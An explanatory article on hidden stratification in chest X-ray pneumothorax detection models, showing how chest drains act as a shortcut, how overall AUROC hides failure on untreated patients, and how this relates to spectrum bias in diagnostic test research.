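# Hidden stratification and chest drains in pneumothorax detection models

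## Pneumothorax, chest drains and how detection models are scored

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse partly or wholly. Doctors usually look for one on a chest X-ray. Since the late 2010s, researchers and companies have built computer models to detect it, training them on thousands of X-rays labelled as showing a pneumothorax or not.

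Many of these models score well overall in large part because they do well on patients who have already been treated and whose X-rays show a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. They do much worse on patients without a drain, including those who haven't been diagnosed yet. This is the best-known case of hidden stratification, in which a single label covers several unlabelled subgroups and the overall score hides a failure on one of them.

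### What an X-ray shows

Some pneumothoraces occur spontaneously, in people with or without known lung disease. Others follow an injury, mechanical ventilation or a medical procedure. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (Taylor, Mielke and Mongan, 2018) puts the risk of pneumothorax at about 4% when a doctor draws fluid from the chest with a needle, even with ultrasound guidance.

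When the patient is upright, the air rises to the top and outer side of the chest. According to Khan, Al-Jahdali and colleagues (2009) in *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*, the edge of the lung then appears on the X-ray as a thin white line, with no lung markings (the branching shadows that normally reach the ribs) beyond it. Many harmless things look similar, including skin folds, large air-filled blisters in the lung, catheters, ECG leads and hospital gowns (Jain, Kandula and colleagues, 2025, *Spontaneous Pneumothorax*).

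Very ill patients often have their X-ray taken lying on their backs. In this position, the air in a pneumothorax rises to the front of the chest, where a front-view film shows no clear edge. According to Khan and colleagues, air at the top of the lung in a supine patient means the pneumothorax is large. For smaller ones, the reader has to rely on indirect signs, such as the "deep sulcus", an unusually dark angle between the diaphragm and the ribs. *Occult pneumothorax, revisited* lists many of these signs, including an unusually sharp outline of the heart. Air can also collect under the lung, where it is often missed. *Thoracic abnormal air collections in patients in the intensive care unit* attributes this partly to readers' poor knowledge of the anatomy.

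Readers miss many pneumothoraces on chest X-rays. The pooled results of Cochrane's *How accurate is chest ultrasonography compared to supine chest radiography*, a review of studies in emergency departments, imply that if 30 of 100 trauma patients had a pneumothorax, supine X-rays would find 14 of them and raise almost no false alarms. *Chest ultrasound vs. Radiograph for pneumothorax diagnosis performed by emergency healthcare workers* (Bouillon-Minois, Burlet and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same average from 15 studies, though the two reviews probably overlap. In individual studies, the share of pneumothoraces found ranged from 9% to 76%. These figures come from checking X-rays against CT scans, which show pockets of air that no one could see on an X-ray. For pneumothoraces large enough to matter clinically, Taylor and colleagues cite studies in which readers found 83% to 86% on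 average.

Missing a pneumothorax isn't always harmful, since a small one often heals by itself. The dangerous form is tension pneumothorax, in which air enters the space freely but can barely leave. Pressure builds until it obstructs blood flow to the heart, and the circulation can collapse. Doctors are supposed to recognise this from the patient's condition, without waiting for an X-ray. X-rays are useful earlier, before tension develops. Taylor and colleagues describe a study of intensive-care patients in which those with an initially misdiagnosed pneumothorax were more likely to progress to tension and stayed longer in intensive care. One risk factor for a late diagnosis was developing the pneumothorax outside the hours when most doctors worked.

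### Why hospital archives fill up with treated patients

Once an X-ray has shown a pneumothorax, doctors can wait and watch, draw the air off with a needle, or insert a drain. *British Thoracic Society Guideline for pleural disease* (Roberts, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) no longer recommends intervening because of size alone, and it recommends drains mainly for patients with high-risk features. Nearly all the X-rays used to develop the models predate it, and most come from American hospitals, so they may well show more drains than current British practice would produce.

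Having a chest drain leads to more X-rays. *British Thoracic Society Clinical Statement on pleural procedures*, by Asciak, Bedawi and colleagues, calls for one within a few hours of insertion to check the tube's position, and suggests considering another after removal in case the air has come back. *Are Routine Chest X-rays Necessary following Thoracic Surgery?* reports that some surgical units X-ray their patients every day until the drain is out, while others do so only when something seems wrong.

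A hypothetical but ordinary patient might have six films. The first shows a pneumothorax and no drain. The second, taken a few hours later, shows a drain and some remaining air, as do the third and fourth on the following days. On the fifth, the lung has expanded but the drain is still in. The sixth, taken after the drain is removed, is clear. The archive now has three films of this patient's pneumothorax with a drain and only one without, which is the only film on which anybody needed help with the diagnosis. Patients who get more treatment have more films. One whom doctors only observe might return for a single check after two to four weeks.

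Surgery further raises the share of pneumothorax X-rays that show a drain. Surgeons routinely leave drains in after heart and lung operations to remove air and fluid. *Is It Safe to Omit Any Chest X‐Ray* gives the usual number of X-rays around a lung or other non-cardiac chest operation as at least four or five. If some air remains in the chest after such an operation, the first X-ray to show it will normally show a drain too, so there is usually no X-ray of the pneumothorax before treatment.

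A drain is therefore a good but imperfect clue to pneumothorax. Doctors also use drains for large collections of fluid around the lung (pleural effusions), infected fluid and blood, all of which Asciak and colleagues list alongside pneumothorax. Some X-rays also show a drain still in place after the air has gone. How strongly drains are associated with pneumothorax depends on which operations a hospital performs and how often it X-rays patients afterwards.

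### Training on labels taken from reports

A detection model is a classifier that takes an image, as a grid of pixels, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Developers train it on films with known labels, adjusting millions of internal numbers so that the scores move towards 1 for films labelled "pneumothorax" and towards 0 for the rest. Any pattern that correlates with the label can reduce the error, even if it is not at the edge of the lung. If chest drains appear more often in films labelled "pneumothorax" than in others, the model can learn to use the drain as well as the pleural line.

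A chest drain may even be easier to detect than the pneumothorax. Manufacturers put a radiopaque line in the tube so that staff can find it on an X-ray. Developers usually shrink the images before training, often to 224 or 256 pixels on a side. Taylor and colleagues noticed that their radiologists had trouble seeing a pneumothorax at that size, and chose 512 pixels instead. If a film is about 40 centimetres across, each pixel in a 224-pixel image covers nearly 2 millimetres. A small drain 4 millimetres wide still covers two pixels, while the edge of the lung is far thinner than one.

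The labels are a weak point too. Having radiologists reread a hundred thousand films would cost too much, so the makers of the large public datasets used software to extract labels from the radiologists' original reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the software has trouble with negation and with expressions of doubt, such as "cannot exclude effusion". In one of their examples, the radiologist had written that nothing suggested pneumonia, but the software labelled the film "pneumonia".

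Pneumothorax labels also have a problem that better software would not fix, because a label taken from a report can contain only what the radiologist noticed. If the radiologist overlooked a small pneumothorax, the film enters the collection as a negative. It will seldom show a drain put in for that pneumothorax, since doctors don't treat a pneumothorax they haven't found, so these errors fall mostly on untreated patients. The word "pneumothorax" on its own also does not distinguish a new finding from one already being treated.

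Four collections supply most of the films in this field. The sizes and origins are largely as Rafferty and Rajan give them.

| Collection | Size | Origin | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 films from 30,805 patients | National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, Maryland | Software run on reports |
| CheXpert | 224,316 films | Stanford Hospital, California, 2002–2017 | Software run on reports |
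| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 films | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | The software made for CheXpert |
| PadChest | 160,868 films | Hospital San Juan, Spain, 2009–2017 | Software run on reports, with manual review of 27% |

ChestX-ray14 averages between three and four films per patient, which fits the pattern of repeated X-rays. A fifth collection, SIIM-ACR, comes from a competition that the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine held in 2019. Entrants had to detect the pneumothorax and outline it on the film.

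Taylor and colleagues had six radiologists review 13,292 films from the team's own hospital and grade any pneumothorax as trace, small, moderate or large. The team also anticipated the drain problem. They counted "trace" cases, in which the air was too slight to see clearly, as negatives, mainly because many of those patients had drains and the training set needed more films with a drain and no visible pneumothorax.

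### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

Suppose a model has scored six films.

| Film | Pneumothorax? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 |
| B | yes | 0.80 |
| C | no | 0.60 |
| D | yes | 0.30 |
| E | no | 0.20 |
| F | no | 0.10 |

To act on the scores, someone has to choose a threshold above which the model flags a film. At 0.25 it flags A, B, C and D. **Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that it flags, here three out of three. **Specificity** is the share of healthy films that it does not flag, here two out of three. **Positive predictive value** is the share of flags that are right, here three out of four. At a threshold of 0.70 it flags only A and B. Specificity and positive predictive value rise to 100%, but sensitivity drops to two out of three because the model misses D.

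Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is, so a value measured at one hospital may not hold at another. The more specific of the two models that Taylor and colleagues selected had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 on a test set where about 9% of films showed a moderate or large pneumothorax, and 71% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of films did, the model would find eight of the ten cases in 1,000 films and raise about 30 false alarms, so roughly one flag in five would be correct.

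A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, at every threshold. The area under it, the **AUROC**, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive film scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Our six films make nine pairs of one positive and one negative. A and B each score higher than all three negatives, while D scores higher than E and F but lower than C. The positive film therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

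AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which is a large part of its appeal to researchers, but it averages over whatever positives are in the test set. The same model from Taylor and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.96 when the test set excluded small pneumothoraces. When they were included, the AUROC fell to 0.86 and the sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.45. The published counts imply that the model found only a little over a quarter of the small ones. On ChestX-ray14, the AUROC was 0.75. Some of this further drop may come from the labels, which were generated by software and do not grade pneumothoraces by size.

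### What the models are for

One use of detection models is to move suspicious films to the front of the reading queue, because hospitals take X-rays faster than radiologists can read them, particularly at night. This should help patients whose pneumothorax is already on a film that no one has opened. Irmici, Cè and colleagues (2023), in *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*, describe a test of one such product on 588 films, in which the average time to diagnosis was about 8 minutes with the software and 69 without. That is a large time saving if it goes to the patients who are still undiagnosed. Taylor and colleagues argue that a sorting tool should put specificity first, because a radiologist will eventually read every film. A patient whose pneumothorax the tool misses waits no longer than they would have without it, but radiologists who see many false alarms learn to ignore the flags.

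The other use is as a second reader, which checks a radiologist's reading of the film during or just after it. This is meant to help patients whose pneumothorax is small or hidden by the supine position, and whom a tired or inexperienced reader would send away. Sensitivity to faint cases matters most here. A model can be useful without being better than the reader, as long as it makes different mistakes. Irmici and colleagues cite a model that had a lower AUROC than two first-year trainees (0.84 against 0.94 and 0.91) but still caught about a tenth of the pneumothoraces that at least one of them had missed.

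A patient with a drain seldom needs either service, because somebody has already made the diagnosis and staff are checking the patient regularly. A flag on such a film can still be useful, since drains sometimes block or slip and air can build up again. But in a sorted queue, moving a treated patient's film up pushes other patients' films further back.

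## How an overall score can hide a failing subgroup

The label "pneumothorax" covers large and small air pockets, upright and supine patients, and films with and without a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) define hidden stratification as the presence of unrecognised subsets of cases in a dataset, which may affect how a model trains, how well it performs and what happens to patients. They attribute the problem to incomplete labelling. In their example, a "lung cancer" label groups solid tumours with subsolid ones, and tumours in the centre of the lung with those near its edge.

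The fuller 2020 version by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, under the same title, keeps this definition but also uses the term for the poor performance itself. The difference matters because almost every medical label covers unlabelled subgroups. The model handles many of these equally well, so they do no harm. The problem arises only when a subgroup is unlabelled and the model does worse on it. Epidemiologists call a closely related problem spectrum effects.

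Some later papers use the term more broadly. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) applies it to failures that depend on properties of the image signal that clinical records don't list. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to whole diagnoses, where a model does well on average but very badly on one of them. Failures of this second kind are much easier to find because the labels already exist and someone only has to break the results down by diagnosis.

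### Why a drain predicts the label

Doctors place a chest drain after diagnosing a pneumothorax, so a patient's first X-ray can show the pneumothorax without a drain. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) make the same point about chest X-ray collections in *Machine learning for medical imaging*.

An imaginary test set of 1,100 films will serve for the rest of the arithmetic.

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
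|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No pneumothorax | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Here 62% of the films with a drain show a pneumothorax, against 2% of the films without one. The drain is a valid statistical predictor, and a model that ignored it would make more errors on films like these. Jones and Glocker (2025) point out in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that even a model with no error on its training data would reproduce the biases in that data. They call a dataset unbiased if, once the signs produced by the disease are known, signs of which group a patient belongs to don't help predict the label. If the definition is extended to drains, this dataset doesn't meet it, because a drain still greatly raises the odds of a pneumothorax when the edge of the lung is too faint to see.

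Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) think it is unproductive to blame the model for this, as they explain in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*. An algorithm can't distinguish patterns caused by disease from patterns caused by hospital routine, and radiologists use routine too, for instance when they ask who ordered a film and why. This is partly fair, but a radiologist who sees a drain also understands that a colleague has probably made the diagnosis already. The radiologist then reads the film for a different purpose, while the model gives the same kind of score with or without a drain.

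### Shortcuts, confounders, leakage and shift

People use several related terms for the drain, often interchangeably. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) tries to separate some of them. It calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and a shortcut only if a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, and others come from how people collected the data. Both apply to the drain, because doctors treat pneumothorax with drains, and repeated X-rays of treated patients raise the share of pneumothorax films that show one. Models tend to pick up a shortcut when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant signs.

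A shortcut affects how a model reaches its score, but it leads to hidden stratification only when the labels don't identify the subgroup on which the model fails. Labelling every test film for drains would reveal the model's failure on untreated patients, even though the model could still use the shortcut. A model can also fail on a subgroup without using a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture model that found 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, which may simply be because subtle fractures are fainter.

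A drain put in for a pneumothorax is an effect of the disease, by way of the diagnosis. That means it isn't strictly a confounder, which Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, define as a common cause of the image and the label. Chest surgery is a confounder, because it can let air into the chest and surgeons leave a drain in afterwards whether or not it does. Comparing only patients who had the same operation would remove the part of the association between drains and pneumothorax that surgery creates, but leave the part that treatment creates. Other devices can cause the disease. *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) gives a causal graph, which three pulmonologists reviewed and agreed on, in which pneumothorax leads to a drain, but it also notes that placing a central venous catheter, a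 line into a large vein, can cause a pneumothorax.

Leakage is a better fit. Lasko and colleagues define an information leak as information, including information about treatment, that is unintentionally present in the training data but won't be available when the model is used. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes a similar case, in which a study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, gives the example of using antibiotics to predict sepsis. A researcher can delete a column from a spreadsheet, but a drain is part of the image, so dealing with it means editing the image or changing how the model learns. Whether the drain counts as a leak also depends on what the model is for. A model used to monitor treated patients for returning air may legitimately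 take the drain into account, because it is present at the time of use.

Distribution shift means that the films a model meets in use differ from those its developers trained or tested it on. Hidden stratification can occur without any shift. If a hospital ran the model on exactly the mix of films in its archive, the overall AUROC would be accurate, but the model would still perform poorly on untreated patients. If the hospital then moved the model to an emergency department where hardly anyone has a drain, the mix would shift and the overall score would fall. Lasko and colleagues note that a model may also do better at a new site simply because an easy subtype is more common there. A good result from an outside hospital is therefore weak reassurance until someone has checked how many of its films show drains.

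### The overall AUROC as a weighted average

An AUROC compares randomly chosen positive films with randomly chosen negative ones. Choosing a positive film at random is the same as first drawing its subgroup, in proportion to size, and then drawing a film from that subgroup. Write *w* for the share of positive films that show a drain. Then

overall AUROC = *w* × AUROC (drain) + (1 − *w*) × AUROC (no drain)

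Both AUROCs on the right compare the subgroup's positives with all the negatives, so they are **shared-negative** AUROCs. The equation is exact if each positive belongs to only one subgroup. Kallus and Zhou (2019) state it for any number of groups in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, a study of scores used to rank people in courts, lending and health care. Overall sensitivity at a fixed threshold is also an average of the subgroup sensitivities, weighted in the same way.

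In the imaginary test set, 80 of the 100 positives have a drain. If a model has an AUROC of 0.95 on those and 0.70 on the other 20, its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. If its AUROC on the undrained positives fell to chance (0.50), the overall AUROC would still be 0.86. The overall AUROC can even improve while the undrained one gets worse: if the drained AUROC rose to 1.00 and the undrained one fell to 0.60, the overall figure would be 0.92.

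The equation also means that a high overall AUROC can't guarantee good performance on undrained films. If 80% of positive films show a drain, a model could score 0.90 overall by performing perfectly on those films and no better than chance on the rest. If only 10% of positives were undrained, it could still score 0.90 with an AUROC of zero on them, meaning that it ranked every undrained pneumothorax below every healthy film.

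The same averaging applies to any subgroup of positive films, not only those with drains. Overall AUROC weights each subgroup by its share of the positive films in the test set, which is appropriate when those shares reflect how much each subgroup matters to the user. They are wrong for a tool meant to find new pneumothoraces, because nearly all the weight should be on films without a drain. The equation also gives a quick check on published results, though the overall AUROC that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report for ChestX-ray14 differs from the weighted average by nearly 0.04.

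### The choice of negatives

The comparisons so far have used the same negative films for every positive film. Changing the negatives affects what an evaluation can detect, and a hypothetical model that detects only drains shows how much in an extreme case. It gives every film with a drain a score of 1 and every other film a score of 0, whether or not the film shows a pneumothorax.

The test set has 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs of a positive and a negative film. In 76,000 of them, the positive has a drain and the negative doesn't, so the model ranks them all correctly. In 23,000 pairs, both films have a drain or neither does, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. In the remaining 1,000 pairs, the negative has a drain and the positive doesn't, so the model ranks them all incorrectly. The overall AUROC is (76,000 + 11,500) / 100,000 = 0.875, which would make the model look like a respectable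 detector.

The table compares this model with two others. The "lung only" model is the one from the previous example, which scored 0.95 on drained pneumothoraces and 0.70 on undrained ones. It does not use drains, and it does worse on undrained pneumothoraces only because they are fainter. The "drain first" model ranks every film with a drain above every film without one. Within each group, it ranks films by the signs in the lung, with an AUROC of 0.80.

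| Comparison | Positives | Negatives | Drain only | Drain first | Lung only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | all | all | 0.875 | 0.944 | 0.90 |
| Shared-negative | drain | all | 0.975 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Shared-negative | no drain | all | 0.475 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Within-group | drain | drain | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Within-group | no drain | no drain | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Aligned | drain | no drain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
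| Misaligned | no drain | drain | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

A **within-group** AUROC compares positives only with negatives that share their drain status. Cases are aligned if they fit the shortcut and misaligned if they go against it. The names vary between fields. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), for example, would call the misaligned comparison the "Background Positive Subgroup Negative" AUC, if films with a drain are the subgroup.

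A developer who picks models by overall AUROC will choose "drain first". The shared-negative rows show a gap between the groups for all three models, but they can't explain it. The gap is 0.23 for "drain first" and 0.25 for "lung only", although "drain first" relies heavily on the drain and "lung only" ignores it. The within-group rows are even less useful for detecting the problem with "drain first", since they show 0.80 in both groups.

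Keeping the same undrained positives and swapping the negatives exposes the shortcut. When the healthy films change from undrained to drained, "lung only" stays at 0.70 and "drain first" drops from 0.80 to 0. On real films, this comparison needs enough healthy-looking films with a drain, and it needs care because those films mostly come from sicker patients and may be harder for other reasons. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes the overall AUROC as the sum of four such comparisons, each weighted by its share of the pairs. In the imaginary test set, the misaligned comparison, between undrained positives and drained negatives, has a weight of 1%. This is why, as *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) argues, standard accuracy measures can't detect a shortcut when the test set has the same bias as the training set. Detecting it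 requires building an unbiased test set or intervening on the suspected feature.

A real network has behaved much like the imaginary drain detector. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a standard network on CheXpert films selected so that drains and pneumothorax went together, then tested it on 100 films spread evenly over the four cells of the grid. Its AUROC was 0.995 on the aligned films and 0.226 on the misaligned ones, so it usually ranked a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above a patient with an untreated pneumothorax. The test set was small and a second network supplied the drain labels, but neither weakness could easily produce such a large gap.

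In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report that their classifier scored 0.840 on ChestX-ray14 films with drains, 0.812 on films without, and 0.839 overall. The first two are within-group scores, because the negatives were also split by drain. The small gap between them gives little evidence about whether the model uses drains, because when the published counts are put into the four-part sum, the misaligned AUROC could be anything from about 0.54 to 1. The drain labels on the negative films are also doubtful, because software assigned them and missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

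Within-group scores have also been misleading outside medicine. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on American court records to predict which defendants would not reoffend. Its within-group AUROC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.74) than for white defendants (0.70). But the model rated a Black defendant who did not reoffend as less likely to reoffend than a white defendant who committed another violent offence only 60% of the time, compared with 81% when the races were reversed.

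Which row matters most depends on where the hospital uses the model. In a clinic where nobody has a drain, the within-group figure for undrained films matters most, and "drain first" would beat "lung only" there if someone set a new threshold for those patients. In a reading queue that mixes ward and emergency patients, "drain first" would rank every film with a drain, including those that show no pneumothorax, ahead of the untreated pneumothoraces.

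### Four proposed causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest four reasons why a model might fail on a subgroup:

- The subgroup is rare, so the model has few examples to learn from.
- Its labels are less accurate, which makes the training signal noisy.
- Its distinguishing signs are subtle, and ordinary training favours the easy cases.
- It lacks a spurious correlate, such as a drain, that helps the model with the other cases.

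All four causes may well apply to untreated pneumothorax. It is a minority of the positive films in these archives, reports miss some of it, small cases are hard to see, and there is no drain. The drain is therefore a clear example of hidden stratification but a poor one for working out which cause lowers performance, since any mixture of the four could produce an observed gap.

Other data in the 2020 paper suggest that a subgroup's rarity does not by itself determine how well a model detects it. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", metal implants made up 11% of the abnormal films and degenerative joint disease 43%. The model's AUROC was 0.98 for the implants and 0.76 for the joint disease. The original labels had caught only 60% of the joint disease, against 85% of the implants, and joint disease is also much harder to see, so the gap could reflect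 label quality, visibility or both. Fractures had the best labels, at 92%, but the model still did better on implants. Visibility therefore seems to matter a lot, which would make a chest drain easier for a model to detect than the pleural line.

### A controlled test on photographs

To separate some of these causes, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs. It has 20 broad classes ("superclasses"), each made up of five equally common subclasses. Dolphins, for example, are a subclass of marine mammals. The team trained an image-recognition network on the 20 broad labels alone, then measured how often it chose the right broad class for images in each subclass. CIFAR-100 already included subclass labels, so the team could check the accuracy for each subclass, which would normally be hidden.

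In some superclasses, accuracy on the worst subclass was more than 30 percentage points below accuracy on the whole superclass. Small groups will differ somewhat by chance, so the team also shuffled the subclass labels within each superclass and measured again. The variance between these random groups was 66% lower on average. Most of the original variance therefore came from real differences between the kinds of object, though chance could account for about a third of it.

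The researchers then damaged the training data for two randomly chosen subclasses, dolphins and mountains. In one version they removed 75% of the subclass's training images. In the other they kept all the images but gave 25% of them a random wrong superclass label.

| | Unaltered | 75% of images dropped | 25% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Its superclass | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
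| Mountain | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Its superclass | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Dropping images lowered the network's accuracy by 14 points on dolphins but by only 4 on their superclass. Dolphins are a fifth of the superclass, so their fall takes about 3 points off its average, and the other four subclasses must have slipped by a point or two as well. Dolphins also began 9 points above their superclass and ended 1 point below it. Someone who compared the two figures only after the images were dropped would have seen no failing subgroup, even though the network now misclassified 36% of dolphins instead of 22%.

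The results for wrong labels are less consistent, with accuracy falling a lot for mountains and only a little for dolphins. CIFAR-100 normally sets aside 100 test images per subclass, so an accuracy near 0.78 has a standard error of about 4 points. The 5-point fall for dolphins could easily be noise, but the other three falls are too large to explain that way.

Jones and Glocker ran a similar label experiment on several collections of medical images, including CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They relabelled 25% of the positive cases as negative in one group of patients, defined by age, sex or race. When a network could hardly identify a patient's group from the image, the damage was too small to detect, because the mislabelled group benefited from the other group's correct labels. When the network could identify the group, as it could from chest X-rays for all three attributes, the damage tended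 to be confined to the mislabelled group.

Missed pneumothoraces could do the same to untreated patients, if a network can tell films with drains from films without. It is not certain how well a network can do this on ordinary archive films. Kina and Petersen's drain detector, trained on a labelled subset of CheXpert, had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 films. Jones and Glocker began to see significant harm above 0.9.

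The experiment with photographs shows that rarity or bad labels can each hurt a subgroup while the overall score barely moves, in an ordinary network and with everything else held fixed. This is hard to show with hospital films, where the causes occur together. The sizes of the effects don't carry over to X-rays. As Varoquaux and Cheplygina note, everyday photo collections have many classes with a lot of variation, while medical ones have few classes that look much alike. A dolphin shares little with the other members of its superclass beyond being a mammal in the water, whereas a pneumothorax with a drain and one without share the sign that the model should learn, which should help the rarer kind. The experiment also covered only two of the four proposed causes. It did not test making the dolphins fainter, or adding an object to the photos of the other marine mammals but not to those of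 the dolphins.

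## Spectrum bias in studies of diagnostic tests

Clinical researchers described much of this problem decades before anyone trained a neural network on X-rays. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test can look better than it is unless the study includes a broad enough range of people, both with and without the disease. A study that compares clearly sick people with clearly healthy ones leaves out the patients a doctor would be unsure about. Ransohoff and Feinstein thought avoiding this and related mistakes might have prevented the early optimism and later disillusionment over two blood tests, carcinoembryonic antigen for cancer and nitro-blue tetrazolium for bacterial infection.

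The problem became known as spectrum bias. First10EM's *Spectrum bias*, a teaching page for emergency doctors, gives the example of chest X-rays, which are very accurate for large tension pneumothoraces in sick patients but miss tiny ones in healthy patients.

### How the mix of patients changes sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is measured only in people with the disease, so it depends on how ill they are. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, explain that a study limited to the "sickest of the sick" will probably overestimate sensitivity, because it leaves out the mild cases that tests tend to miss. Specificity depends on the people without the disease. If they are the "wellest of the well", such as student volunteers, few of them have anything that could cause a false positive. In practice, patients without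 the disease have usually come to the doctor because of some other illness.

Kohn and colleagues illustrate the effect on specificity with a study of a hormone that rises in heart failure. Among the breathless emergency patients in that study, 842 did not have acute heart failure. Of these, 72 had a chronically weak heart but were breathless for another reason, and their hormone levels averaged about three times those of the other 770. The test's specificity was 76%. Excluding those 72 patients would have raised it to about 82% without changing sensitivity.

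Leaving out unclear results can inflate both sensitivity and specificity. In two studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg, with a total of 146 patients, sensitivity was 100% and specificity 95%. A third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required operators to answer yes or no even when the scan was ambiguous. Its sensitivity was 70% and its specificity 89%. Kohn and colleagues suspect that the first two studies had excluded the ambiguous scans. Leaving small pneumothoraces out of the test set similarly inflated the measured performance of the pneumothorax model built by Taylor and colleagues.

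*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses a simulation to show why a test's accuracy varies with the population studied. Suppose that anyone whose true blood sugar is 7 or more has diabetes, and that the test measures blood sugar with some error. A person with a true value of 7.1 can easily test below 7, but a person with a true value of 12 hardly ever will. Most errors therefore involve people near the cut-off, and the test's accuracy depends on how many such people the study includes. In one simulated population, where 20% of people had the disease and the true values formed a single peak with many people near the cut-off, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. When the values formed two separate peaks, with the same 20% diseased, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%.

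A case-control study, in which researchers recruit sick and healthy people separately, can easily produce a distribution with two humps. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. Another tests a cross-section of the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first study's figures, but 50% based on the second's. That difference might well change the decision to prescribe antibiotics.

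Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) looked for such effects in 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests. They concluded that flawed studies may overestimate accuracy, particularly if the patients are unrepresentative. But the mix of patients doesn't affect the accuracy of every test. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review in which only about a third of 23 meta-analyses showed sensitivity or specificity varying significantly with how common the disease was.

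### The urine dipstick

The best-known demonstration of spectrum bias involves the urine dipstick, a strip that changes colour when urine contains signs of infection. In *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992) studied 366 consecutive adults whose doctors had ordered a urine test at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before the test, the doctors recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Laboratory staff who did not know these estimates then used the dipstick and grew a culture to establish whether the patient had an infection.

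The dipstick found 92% of infections among the 107 patients whom the doctors had thought more likely than not to be infected, and 56% among the other 259. The second figure is imprecise, but the confidence intervals don't overlap. The doctors' suspicions couldn't have influenced the staff, so the most likely explanation is that patients with many typical symptoms had more of the substances that the strip detects.

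Wright and Safranek (2006), in *Urine Dipstick for Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection*, later collected both sensitivity and specificity for several groups of patients.

| Patients | Probability of infection before the test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant women without symptoms | 6% | 68% | 87% |
| Children with symptoms | 20% | 83% | 85% |
| Elderly people with symptoms | 30% | 82% | 71% |
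| Unselected primary care patients with symptoms | 55% | 90% | 65% |
| Women with symptoms but no vaginal complaints | 90% | 75% | 82% |

In the first four rows, sensitivity mostly rises and specificity falls as infection becomes more likely. This is consistent with the effect of a cut-off. Lachs and colleagues counted a culture as positive only above 100,000 bacteria per millilitre, so a patient with slightly fewer counted as uninfected even though the strip might well react. Such patients are probably more common among people with symptoms. The last row breaks the pattern, so the probability of infection can't be the only factor. The groups also come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

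### Bias or effect?

Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" because tests naturally perform differently in different groups. Lachs and colleagues found sensitivities of 92% and 56% in two groups of patients. Both figures can be correct for their own group, and a study that reports both isn't biased. The term "bias" applies when a study covers only some of the relevant patients, or averages over all of them, and someone then applies its result to a group for which it is wrong. By this reasoning, a difference in performance between pneumothorax films with and without a chest drain is a spectrum effect, but quoting the overall score as the model's accuracy on untreated patients would be a bias.

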